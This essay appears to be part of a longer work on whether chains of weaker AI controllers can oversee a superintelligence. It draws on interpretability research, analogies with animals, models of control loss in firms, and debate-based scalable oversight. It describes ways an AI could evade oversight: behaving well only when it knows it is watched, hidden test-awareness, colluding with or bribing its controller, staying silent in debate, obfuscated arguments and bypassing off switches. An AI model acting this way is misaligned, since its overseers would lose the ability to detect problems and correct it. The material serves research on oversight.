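Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain a network completely, by breaking it into parts they could understand and describing how the parts work together. This has proved difficult, and the team now spends more of its time on work that could make AI safer immediately or within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

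*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way of doing the translation. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to describe the list in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to contain real information about the model's state. When the researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed these findings by other methods. A gorilla facing a human with a spear had no comparable way to find out whether the human was behaving well only because he was being watched.

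However, the method rewards descriptions for helping the second copy recover the numbers, and doesn't directly reward them for being true or understandable to people. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that works for them but misleads people. The translator also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a translator for AI 10 would be another AI 10, and people would be trusting one superintelligence to tell them what another was thinking.

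Inspecting models from the inside is becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore miss more of its thinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a similar warning based on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

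Inspection is also better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic that such work can "demonstrate misalignment", but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". So if AI 3 in a chain looks inside AI 4 and finds a plot, it can reject AI 4, but if it finds nothing, it still doesn't have a good reason to approve it.

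Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. On this view, networks looked too tangled to understand mainly because of several ordinary problems, most of which can be fixed. If Cammarata is right, people have a much bigger advantage over the apes than most researchers thought. But researchers who know what each neuron does may still be far from knowing what a whole network will do. Anthropic has also scaled back its goals, and Nanda, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

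### Was it intelligence that put people in charge?

People who use the ape comparison assume that humans dominate apes because humans are more intelligent. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* began with someone asking what happens between other species. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards kill them fairly often. The person who asked, a non-expert who invited corrections, knew of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the rest. Perhaps humans differ from other animals in kind, and a small lead in intelligence would give little advantage without that difference.

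Several people in the discussion thought the difference was language and the culture people build with it. They cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people succeed mainly by copying what others have worked out. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory, but people are much better at learning by watching. European explorers who lost their supplies often died in places where hunter-gatherers had lived for generations, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the local food. Some isolated groups forgot how to make boats when their numbers fell too low. Another commenter quoted the writer David Chapman, who points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the huge growth in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from people being born cleverer.

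If this is right, the comparison with apes is less frightening. A species can start accumulating culture only once, and people already have. AI might become considerably more intelligent than people without the gap ever growing as large as the one between people and chimpanzees.

The usual reply is that people became powerful by sharing knowledge, and AI can do this much better. A brilliant surgeon can spend ten years training a student who never becomes quite as good, whereas a brilliant AI can copy itself exactly. Language conveys knowledge slowly and incompletely, and AIs may find better ways to share it. One participant in the discussion wondered how much this would matter, since going from sharing knowledge badly to sharing it well may be a smaller step than starting to share it at all. That may be right, but a smaller step can still be dangerous. Ten thousand copies of a human genius,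 each thinking ten thousand times as fast as a person, would be very hard to control even if no copy ever had a thought that a person couldn't have.

Still, the source of an AI's advantage matters to controllers. If it comes from numbers, speed and sharing, people can reduce it by running fewer copies, running them more slowly or not letting them talk to one another. They can't reduce raw intelligence in a similar way. Being able to reduce an advantage could help with building a chain. For instance, AI 2 might be the same model as AI 1 but with ten times as many copies, and people could close the gap by switching off nine-tenths of them, but only while they controlled the computers.

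### What could ants ask for?

Most of these arguments are about whether a superintelligence would obey. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, assumes that it would and asks whether people could give it sensible instructions. People can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. The humans describe the results in a series of short memoirs.

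In one memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover a significant part of the land, drop them next to colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which makes the humans genuinely sad. The ants would have been better off with no humans at all. But they could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

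In another memoir, the humans can study anything but may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They discover that a fungus is killing the colonies, and they lead infected ants away from the others. They aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand what it was, and many of the colonies collapse.

The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. In it, humans try to do what ants would want if ants understood as much as humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what that is, and it gave up asking the ants long ago. After some controversy, it has concluded that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop at high speed.

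The ants have no good option. If they forbid whatever they can't understand, they rule out the drug along with the farms. If they allow it, they either risk getting the farms or leave everything to the Council, which may just be acting on its own ideas of what is good for ants. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers are thinking about AI with a smaller lead over people than people have over ants, but doesn't claim that the problem is hopeless.

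Conitzer considers several kinds of AI that others might have in mind. AI might come to understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. But he sees no good reason to expect AI to stop there, and suggests that people may already be near the limit of what they can understand with quantum physics, which they still don't grasp intuitively after a century. Or AI might be far ahead of people only in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, which would still be dangerous.

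Another possibility is an AI that isn't superintelligent itself but can build one that is. Such an AI would be very close to an intermediate controller. Conitzer thinks it would probably understand no better than people do how things look to a superintelligence, though it might be of some help in aligning one.

Suppose a lizard, a rat and a monkey form a chain between the ants and the humans, and each can talk to its neighbours. The humans want to use the antifungal drug, so they explain to the monkey that a powder will stop the ants from dying. The monkey passes on what it can to the rat, and so on down to the ants, who hear only that more of them will live. The ants agree. They still don't understand the drug, but they don't need to, because they can judge the outcome. This is Armstrong's division of labour again. As long as the intermediates are honest, they have solved the problem of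 the fungus.

Intermediate controllers might also catch some bad plans. If the humans wanted to keep every ant alive by sealing it in its own glass tube, the lizard might realise that ants wouldn't like this and ask them in a form they could answer. A human could do that too, and would probably know more about ants than the lizard does, but the ants have a better chance of telling whether the lizard is deceiving them than whether a human is.

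The chain can't do anything similar for the spaceships. Ants have no opinion on time passing at different speeds, so the lizard has nothing to translate and pass up. Neither the lizard nor the rat will understand the question. If the monkey is the first to make any sense of it, the monkey has to decide on the ants' behalf. It is then doing the Council's job while knowing less than the Council about both ants and physics. Small gaps between neighbours don't guarantee that an idea can reach the bottom of the chain. If it can't, the intermediates have only passed the problem on to one another.

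People would probably get further than ants because they have language and can learn. Few people would have invented Arabic numerals, but most can use them once taught. Similarly, AI 1 might be able to teach the person enough to follow part of a plan that would have made no sense coming straight from AI 10. The comparison with ants may therefore exaggerate the problem, though nobody knows how much people can be taught, or how they would find out that a lesson had left out something they would object to.

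### Three uses of a comparison

A comparison between species can provide a counterexample, a rough frequency or a mechanism, and people often argue as if one comparison provided all three. A single real case is enough for a counterexample, which refutes the claim that something is impossible. Estimating roughly how often something happens requires a fair number of cases that resemble the one in question. A mechanism explains why something happened, and it applies to AI only if the same causes are at work there.

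The claim that no less intelligent species has ever controlled a more intelligent one is about an absence of cases, so it can't be a counterexample. It also doesn't prove that control is impossible, because things can happen without precedent. No species had vaccinated its young before humans did, for example. Cuckoos and babies show that the less capable can sometimes steer the more capable, but neither has control. The story of the gorillas is a counterexample to a different claim, that a stronger body is enough to keep a species in charge.

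The claim that no species has controlled a more intelligent one doesn't give us a failure rate, because gorillas never set out to control people and there is no sign that any other species has attempted anything comparable. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from a track record by adding one to the number of successes and dividing by the number of attempts plus two. If a hundred species had tried to control a more intelligent one and all had failed, the rule would give the next attempt a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. With no attempts, it gives one half, as it does for anything we have no record of.

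The comparison with apes is strongest as an explanation of how control is lost. Apes had no influence over what humans came to want, and once humans could outplan them, apes could do nothing about it. A superintelligence could outplan people in the same way, so this part of the case made by Yampolskiy and others who think control is impossible is well supported. But unlike the apes, people have some influence over what an AI wants, at least while it is still weak enough to correct. The comparison therefore supports the pessimists only to the extent that training and inspection fail, and evidence of that failure has to come from AI systems.

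Less intelligent animals can hold their own against more intelligent ones, as leopards do against chimpanzees, so the more intelligent animal doesn't always win. But a leopard can only kill a chimpanzee or frighten it up a tree. It can't get the chimpanzee to do anything useful, so the example doesn't show that less intelligent animals can control more intelligent ones.

How often the leopard claim holds depends entirely on which pairs of species one counts. Among all pairs that live side by side, the cleverer species rarely runs the other's life. Among pairs in which one species has built up a culture over thousands of years, the cleverer one normally does, because that species is always ours. People and AI would both have such a culture, which is true of no pair of living species.

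The leopard's mechanism is more useful, because it shows that the less clever side can win if the contest depends on something else. Cleverness doesn't help a chimpanzee much once a leopard has hold of it. People start with some advantages of this kind, since they own the computers and the power stations. They can also commit themselves in advance. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gave the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly locked the steering wheel will beat a cleverer one, whose best response is to swerve.

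A switch that stops an AI automatically unless people keep renewing its permission to run works a bit like the locked wheel, because the AI gains nothing by waiting for people to lose their nerve. But as with any other off switch, an AI might bypass it or persuade people to let it keep running, whereas chimpanzees can't persuade a leopard not to use its teeth.

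## Rulers, boards and experts: chains of command among people

People constantly give orders to others who know more than they do. A health minister who can't perform surgery tells officials to shorten waiting lists, the officials instruct hospital managers, and the managers instruct surgeons. Most patients then get their operations. Organisations like this are the closest real examples of long chains of controllers. The minister is at the top of the organisation chart but corresponds to the person at the bottom of the AI chain, and the surgeons correspond to AI 10.

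People in charge can also lose control while keeping their title. Pepin the Short was chief official to the king of the Franks and governed in his name for years before deposing him in 751. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. A minister who signs whatever officials draft, for example, has only formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an employer who gives an employee more real authority gets more initiative from the employee but has less control.

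### How much of an order survives

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that only a fraction of each superior's intentions survives each level of an organisation. If that fraction is 90 per cent, 59 per cent remains after five levels and 35 per cent after ten. At this rate, about two-thirds of the person's intentions would be lost by the time an order reached AI 10.

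This can happen even if everyone is honest. Williamson had in mind psychology experiments in which people pass information along a line. Each person believes they have passed on everything important, yet information still gets lost.

Williamson was trying to explain what limits the size of firms. A manager has time to oversee only a few people, so a firm that keeps hiring workers needs more levels, and each level loses some control. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives a simple version. If a firm has n levels, counting the owner as the first, and each manager oversees s people, it has sⁿ⁻¹ workers. If a fraction a of control survives each level, then

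output = (a × s)ⁿ⁻¹

Each new level therefore multiplies the workforce by s but output only by a × s. Suppose that each manager oversees five people and 90 per cent of control survives each level. Each worker would produce goods worth twice a worker's wage if nothing were lost, and managers earn 30 per cent more than the people directly below them. In units of one worker's wage, the firm's accounts look like this:

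| Levels | Workers | Value of output | Total pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 7 |
| 4 | 125 | 182 | 168 | 14 |
| 5 | 625 | 820 | 844 | −23 |

The owner should stop at four levels. Small improvements at each level add up in a long chain: if each level kept 95 per cent of control instead of 90, 60 per cent would remain after ten levels instead of 35. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated several remedies in organisations with 3 to 11 levels, including mentoring and a second hierarchy alongside the first.

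In questionnaires from 215 departments, control by results passed through three levels with fairly little loss, but control over how people did their work had almost no consistency from one level to the next. If AI chains were similar, an order to keep the hospitals supplied might reach AI 10 without the limits on how to do it. A single percentage for how much of an order gets through also doesn't show which part was lost, and an AI that carried out 90 per cent of its instructions would still be a disaster if it ignored "without hurting anyone".

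Real organisations have shortcuts that the model leaves out. A minister can walk into a hospital and ask a nurse how long patients have been waiting. The person in an AI chain could also question AI 10 directly, but might not understand the answer or be able to tell whether it was true.

### Can an owner keep adding levels?

Williamson assumed that some control is lost at each level but didn't derive this from how people behave. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, modelled that behaviour and got a very different result. In their model, employees would rather not work, and each chooses how much of the week to work. Supervisors check them at random. An employee caught working only half the week gets half pay, while one who isn't checked gets full pay.

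An owner who does all the checking can't employ many people, because the more there are, the less often the owner can check each one and the less each one works. But the owner can hire supervisors and check them instead. If the owner can keep ten workers working hard enough, then ten supervisors will work just as hard under the same rules, and so will the ten workers under each supervisor, because everyone is as likely to be checked as before. As long as the owner earns more by running a team of ten than by doing a worker's job, the firm can grow without limit, and its profits grow with it.

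This is the inductive argument for chains, and it works in Calvo and Wellisz's firm. It stops working if employees know when someone is watching, because they will then work only at those times. An owner with 40 hours a week to watch the supervisors can get a total of 40 hours of work out of them. The supervisors can use those hours to get 40 hours out of the workers, and adding more levels can't increase that number. Random checks restore the result, but only if employees can't tell when one is happening. That condition is worrying for AI, because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

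The model also assumes that supervisors and workers are equally able and that a supervisor who checks someone learns the truth, but in an AI chain every controller checks something more capable than itself. *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) shows that employees can use information their employer lacks to get more for themselves, and that an employer who tries to recover some of that gain makes the firm less efficient. This inefficiency depends partly on how many levels the firm has, so it limits the firm's size.

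Mookherjee describes another version, by Yingyi Qian, in which middle managers' effort affects revenue directly. If nobody works quite full time, the losses multiply again and revenue falls towards zero as the owner adds levels. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why supervisors' effort should matter except through the people they supervise. In an AI chain, a controller's effort clearly matters directly, because each controller also interprets orders and shortens reports. So Qian's model is probably a better guide to AI chains than Calvo and Wellisz's.

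### When the supervisor takes a bribe

Supervisors in Calvo and Wellisz's model always report what they find, but in Jean Tirole's 1986 model, which Mookherjee also explains, they can make a deal with the people they supervise.

Imagine a mine where coal is easy to dig in some places and hard in others, and only the miner knows which he has. A miner with easy coal could say it was hard, dig the smaller amount the owner expects from hard coal, and spend the rest of the week resting. To prevent this, the owner offers a bonus of £100 a week for digging the full amount. The owner then hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that the coal is easy. With proof, the owner can demand the full amount without paying the bonus. But the miner will pay the supervisor up to £100 to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse.

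The owner can stop the bribery in two ways:

- Pay the supervisor at least £100 for each proof. If proof turns up in half of all weeks, the owner can cut the supervisor's basic pay by £50 a week, so that average pay stays the same. But most people dislike uncertain pay, and the supervisor will want extra money to put up with it.
- Expect less coal from the hard places. Miners then gain less by lying, so the owner can offer a smaller bonus and the bribes shrink too, but the mine produces less.

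The best contract usually combines the two. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk at all, the owner loses nothing and can in effect sell the supervisor the business. If the supervisor can't bear any risk, rewards are useless. Such a supervisor may still be worth hiring, though, because they will gladly produce proof that the coal is hard when that helps the miner.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives examples of such three-level chains. One runs from a restaurant owner through a head waiter to a waiter, and another from the economics profession through a PhD adviser to a student. Tirole also shows how a supervisor can be worthless to the owner. Suppose an engineer checks a worker's output for faulty parts, and the owner sees only that parts have arrived. If the engineer can always report fewer faults and secretly share the gains with the worker, the owner learns nothing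 from the engineer, however much the owner pays. As evidence that such alliances exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organisations mostly sided with their workers and told their superiors little.

Tirole argues that long working relationships make these alliances easier to maintain. That would help explain why organisations use outside consultants, rotate civil servants and rely on impersonal rules. People could rotate AI controllers too, but swapping one copy of a model for another would do little good if the copies had the same reasons to cooperate, possibly even without a bribe.

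Paying for proof is also harder when the stakes are higher. The miner will never offer more than £100, because that is all he gains by lying. An AI hiding a plan to take over the world could promise its controller a share of the world, and people have nothing that valuable to offer. The second remedy, leaving the agent with less to gain, looks better. People could limit what each AI can do with a successful lie, though they would then get less work out of it. Tirole's supervisor can also hide proof but can't fake it, while an AI supervisor might be able to do both.

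### The eight-year-old employer

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra offers a comparison in which the employer is far less able than the staff. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. He must hire someone to run the company and look after him until he grows up. Many adults apply because the prize is so large. In one version, some are saints who want to help, some sycophants who want to please him in the short run, and some schemers who want the money. In the 2023 version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, Cotra says that interviews, work trials and even references may not show who has the child's interests at heart, because a schemer can do well in all of them.

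Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, suggests in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that the child could get the candidates to point out each other's lies, and might then only have to verify some basic facts. If one candidate says that another has been to prison, an eight-year-old can ask the prison. But if one says that a rival's investment plan would quietly move the company's profits to the rival's brother, and the rival replies that this is a normal way to save tax, the child is no better off than before.

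Karnofsky is unsure whether the child could judge such an argument. The candidates might also agree to keep quiet about each other and share the money, like Tirole's miner and supervisor. Karnofsky proposes using AIs that differ enough to make such agreements difficult, and rewarding them differently. For example, one AI might be rewarded only for finding and repairing security holes, much as Tirole's supervisor is paid for proof. Several AIs could also compete at this job. If each had to find holes that the others had missed, an AI that kept one secret for later use would lose its reward, and another AI might report the hole anyway.

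A defender of chains might suggest that the child hire a ten-year-old, who would hire a twelve-year-old, and so on up to an adult. The child would find the ten-year-old easier to judge than a banker, but the schemers could still befriend the sixteen-year-old. The child would hear about it only if every younger child in between noticed and passed it on.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's company that runs fifty times as fast as its chief executive has a different problem, which arises even if the staff are entirely honest. They do ten weeks of work during the chief executive's eight-hour day, and almost two years of work during a two-week holiday. When the chief executive takes ten minutes to make a decision, the staff wait more than eight hours of their time for it.

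Loyal staff would soon bring the chief executive only a few big questions, with the options already worked out, and settle the rest by guessing what the chief executive would say. The chief executive would keep formal authority, but real authority would move to the staff without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Christiano made a similar point in 2014, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, writing that it becomes harder for people to control events directly when machines do nearly all productive work, including management and the design of new machines.

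AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people don't generally seem to lose power when they own software far more capable than they are, even if it makes many decisions while doing what they want. A bank, for example, stays in charge of a fraud filter that blocks payments faster than any clerk could. But the bank can tell the filter in advance what to look for and review its mistakes when it has time. A slow chief executive can do the same for routine work, but urgent new problems that no rule covers are harder.

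### Competing for the approval of the weak

The commenter who hoped to benefit from rivalry among Godzillas cited markets and science as well as elections and small states. Customers do better when they can choose between competing companies than when they face a monopoly, partly because companies with better products work hard to prove it. Scientists who can refute one another discover more truth than an intellectual monopoly would.

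The commenter didn't think this meant creating more monsters. People who would otherwise run two copies of monster A could run one A and one B, so the total would stay the same. If people hold something that can help either monster win, both have a reason to please them. People can then support whichever monster is more helpful and repeat the contest with its successors. Another participant pointed out that developers already do something like this in training when they keep the version of a model whose answers people prefer.

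The reply that people would be insignificant in such a fight rests partly on how easily AIs could copy themselves, which might soon make them too strong to need human support. Someone else added that rivalry can make the powerful exploit the weak more ruthlessly. In their view, the outcome depends on whether the weak can choose between the rivals, as customers can between shops but a village caught between two armies usually can't.

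This seems right about the long run. Voters, workers and taxpayers have all held something that politicians need. *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes an unnamed head of an AI company as saying that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose that leverage. But while AIs still need computers, electricity and permission that people can withhold, competition gives people a real advantage that they should use.

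### What holds human chains together

A minister who can't tell whether an official is taking bribes can rely on police, auditors and judges who are about as capable as the official and don't report to that official. *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes the survival of the United States to such checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been good or wise, and argues that nobody, including an AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Courts can already punish AI companies, which helps to control the people who build a chain, but they could punish AI 10 itself only if somebody could still enforce the sentence.

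The law may also be too slow. Rose Hadshar, a researcher quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks developed over centuries at human speed will automatically work for AI. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use AI themselves to oversee governments and companies that use it, with people still in charge. That would make the courts faster, but judges would then need a way to control their own AIs.

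People in human chains also have similar abilities. The minister could probably have become a competent surgeon with enough training, and no surgeon is clever enough to fool every colleague, patient and journalist for long. Even Yudkowsky's chain of people with rising IQs covers only the human range. In a chain of AIs, each AI would be similar in ability to the controller before it, but AI 10 would not be similar to the person at the start.

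Most staff know they can be replaced. A hospital that sacks a surgeon can hire another who trained elsewhere and has no loyalty to the first. AIs are easier to replace in some ways, since people could switch off AI 1 and start a different model the same afternoon. But AI 10 is harder to replace, because another copy would have the same faults, a weaker model might not be able to do the job, and by then a country might depend on AI 10 to run its electricity grid.

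Employees also need their wages, so an official who wants to defy the minister has to think about rent, a pension and finding another job. An AI doesn't need wages, but it does need chips and electricity, and people can cut these off much faster than lost pay would force an official to give in. This is a stronger hold than pay, as long as people can still switch the AI off. It would weaken if AI 10 came to run the power stations, because people would then depend on AI 10 for their own electricity.

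## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

Cutting off an AI's electricity helps only if people do it in time, so they have to know when something is wrong. In a chain, each controller has to detect this in a system more capable than itself. If no controller could do this for even one such system, adding more links would not help.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who looked for them by dividing by each prime in turn would find the first, 83, on the 23rd attempt, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the difference is so large that a common form of encryption depends on it.

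A child with a calculator could check the two primes by multiplying them, even if a hostile superintelligence supplied them. But if the superintelligence says that it looked for factors and found none, one multiplication won't show whether it is lying. People would face the same difficulty if it told them that its plan had no hidden dangers.

### Questioning someone you don't trust

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

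Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they don't, she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So he can check her claim without seeing the colours himself, as long as she doesn't know how the coin landed.

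Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can question a prover with unlimited computing power to check any calculation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take an astronomically long time to do.

But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that such results cover only tasks with precise mathematical definitions. Nobody has a formula for a good contract, so an AI that writes contracts has to learn from human judgements. Theorists treat these judgements as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings can't be inspected. Shamir's theorem doesn't hold in general for calculations that use an oracle.

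Suppose an AI writes a contract with 10,000 clauses, and a single bad clause would ruin the client. If there is one bad clause, a lawyer who reads 500 clauses at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and the AI has no reason to help. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. If the client could tolerate up to 100 bad clauses and the contract had more than 100, the lawyer's 500 would include at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives further interactive proofs for tasks that consult an oracle.

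Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to assume robustness when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. The assumption is reasonable for grading essays, but less so for safety, where one line of code can let an intruder in.

### Setting a second AI against the first

The lawyer would do much better with a second AI whose job was to find the bad clause. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach in 2018 and called it debate. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one wins.

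A debate between two AIs can reduce a big question to one small enough for a person to check. Suppose one AI has written a large change to a company's software, and a second AI says that one function gives a wrong result. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't work as the first claims. The first quotes the library's manual, and the second says that the company runs a different version from the one the manual describes. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

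The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that an honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In one of their methods, A claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in "yes", and B disputes it:

1. A says what the calculation looked like halfway through.
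2. B says which half contains a mistake.
3. They do the same with that half, and continue until only one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds.
4. The judge checks that step.

If A is honest, every step is right and A wins. If A is lying, at least one half must contain a mistake, and B can find which half by redoing the calculation. Halving a billion steps down to one would take about 30 rounds, and a person would have to judge only that one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checkable version of their main theorem for human judgements that vary at random.

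The mathematics is therefore solid, but it rests on assumptions that may be false:

- A patient person with enough time could have judged the whole argument by reading it. A superintelligence may reach some conclusions by reasoning that has no such version.
- The debaters can predict accurately how people would judge any step.
- Human judgement defines the right answer. Judges may be inconsistent, provided that small changes in their judgements don't affect the conclusion much, but the theory doesn't protect against mistakes that nearly all of them make.
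- The two AIs are about equally able, and one of them has a reason to tell the truth.

Open-ended questions are harder for all of these methods. Suppose two AIs debate whether a new pension system would be fair. The debate may show that the answer depends on whether people in their twenties should pay more than people in their sixties, but the judge still can't settle that question, and different judges will answer it differently. If most judges are over sixty, both AIs will learn what such judges like to hear.

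The AIs might also stop arguing. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users accept A's answer unless B objects. If both AIs prefer that a bad plan go ahead, B can stay silent, like Tirole's supervisor who hides proof from the mine's owner.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Some arguments are too long to write out in full, so the debaters have to break each claim into smaller claims. A dishonest debater, A, can exploit this against an honest one, B. Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes and A claims that N is prime. A quick test proves that N has factors without revealing them, so both debaters know that A is wrong. A divides the numbers below N into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. B has to choose a range to dispute but doesn't know where the factors are. Whichever range B chooses, A divides it into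 ten again. After enough rounds they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor, so A wins.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge could run the quick test in this example, but most claims have no such test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem also arose naturally in earlier experiments. Its solution is to have B estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. A then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach a last one, which a person judges. A earns points for being right about B's errors.

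When A claims that N is prime, B can say that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. A doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong and earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can always find estimates good enough for this without using vastly more computing power than A, provided that A splits each claim into only a few parts. (The limit they prove on B's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra part.)

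The catch is that an honest A can also lose. To be sure of winning, it needs an argument that is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

and a stable argument is one with a low ρ. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and A claims that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step is enough to remove any guarantee about the conclusion.

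If A has only delicate arguments, B can defeat them even when they are correct. A controller that used this method would reject some good plans, which is better than accepting bad ones. But people who saw it repeatedly reject good plans might be tempted to overrule it.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects it. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out an AI that answers nearly everything honestly but lies once about something very important.

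### Judges who make mistakes

The theorems about debate leave the final judgement to people, who get tired and misread things. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes such mistakes in its model. More checks catch more lies, but each one gives the person another chance to reject something true by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at each check a false claim survives half the time and the person wrongly rejects a true one 2 per cent of the time. With five checks, about 3 per cent of false claims and 90 per cent of true ones get through. With twenty, almost no false claims get through, but the person rejects about a third of the true ones.

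Several small checks are often better than one big one. In an example about multiplying large tables of numbers, Zhang and colleagues found that five small random tests could meet their standard, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort could not. But they assumed how hard each task would be for a person rather than measuring it. In their simulations, one language model questioned another about hard exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

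In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People gave an answer, questioned a chatbot about it and then answered again, knowing that the chatbot was usually but not always right. For each person, the researchers chose three questions that the chatbot had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had answered incorrectly.

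People were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the chatbot. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had simply accepted its original answers. Half of them had also seen the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, rather like a short debate. This didn't make them more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. This is promising because a controller's main job is to catch the stronger system's mistakes.

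In the second, more thorough study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the AI's answer and reasoning first, and half also got an AI-written list of things to look up to check the answer. The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, and people without it 74 per cent.

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened although some of them earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have found that some of the AI's statements were true and taken this as support for its conclusion.

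Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but it would be easy to let overseers form their own view before they see the AI's.

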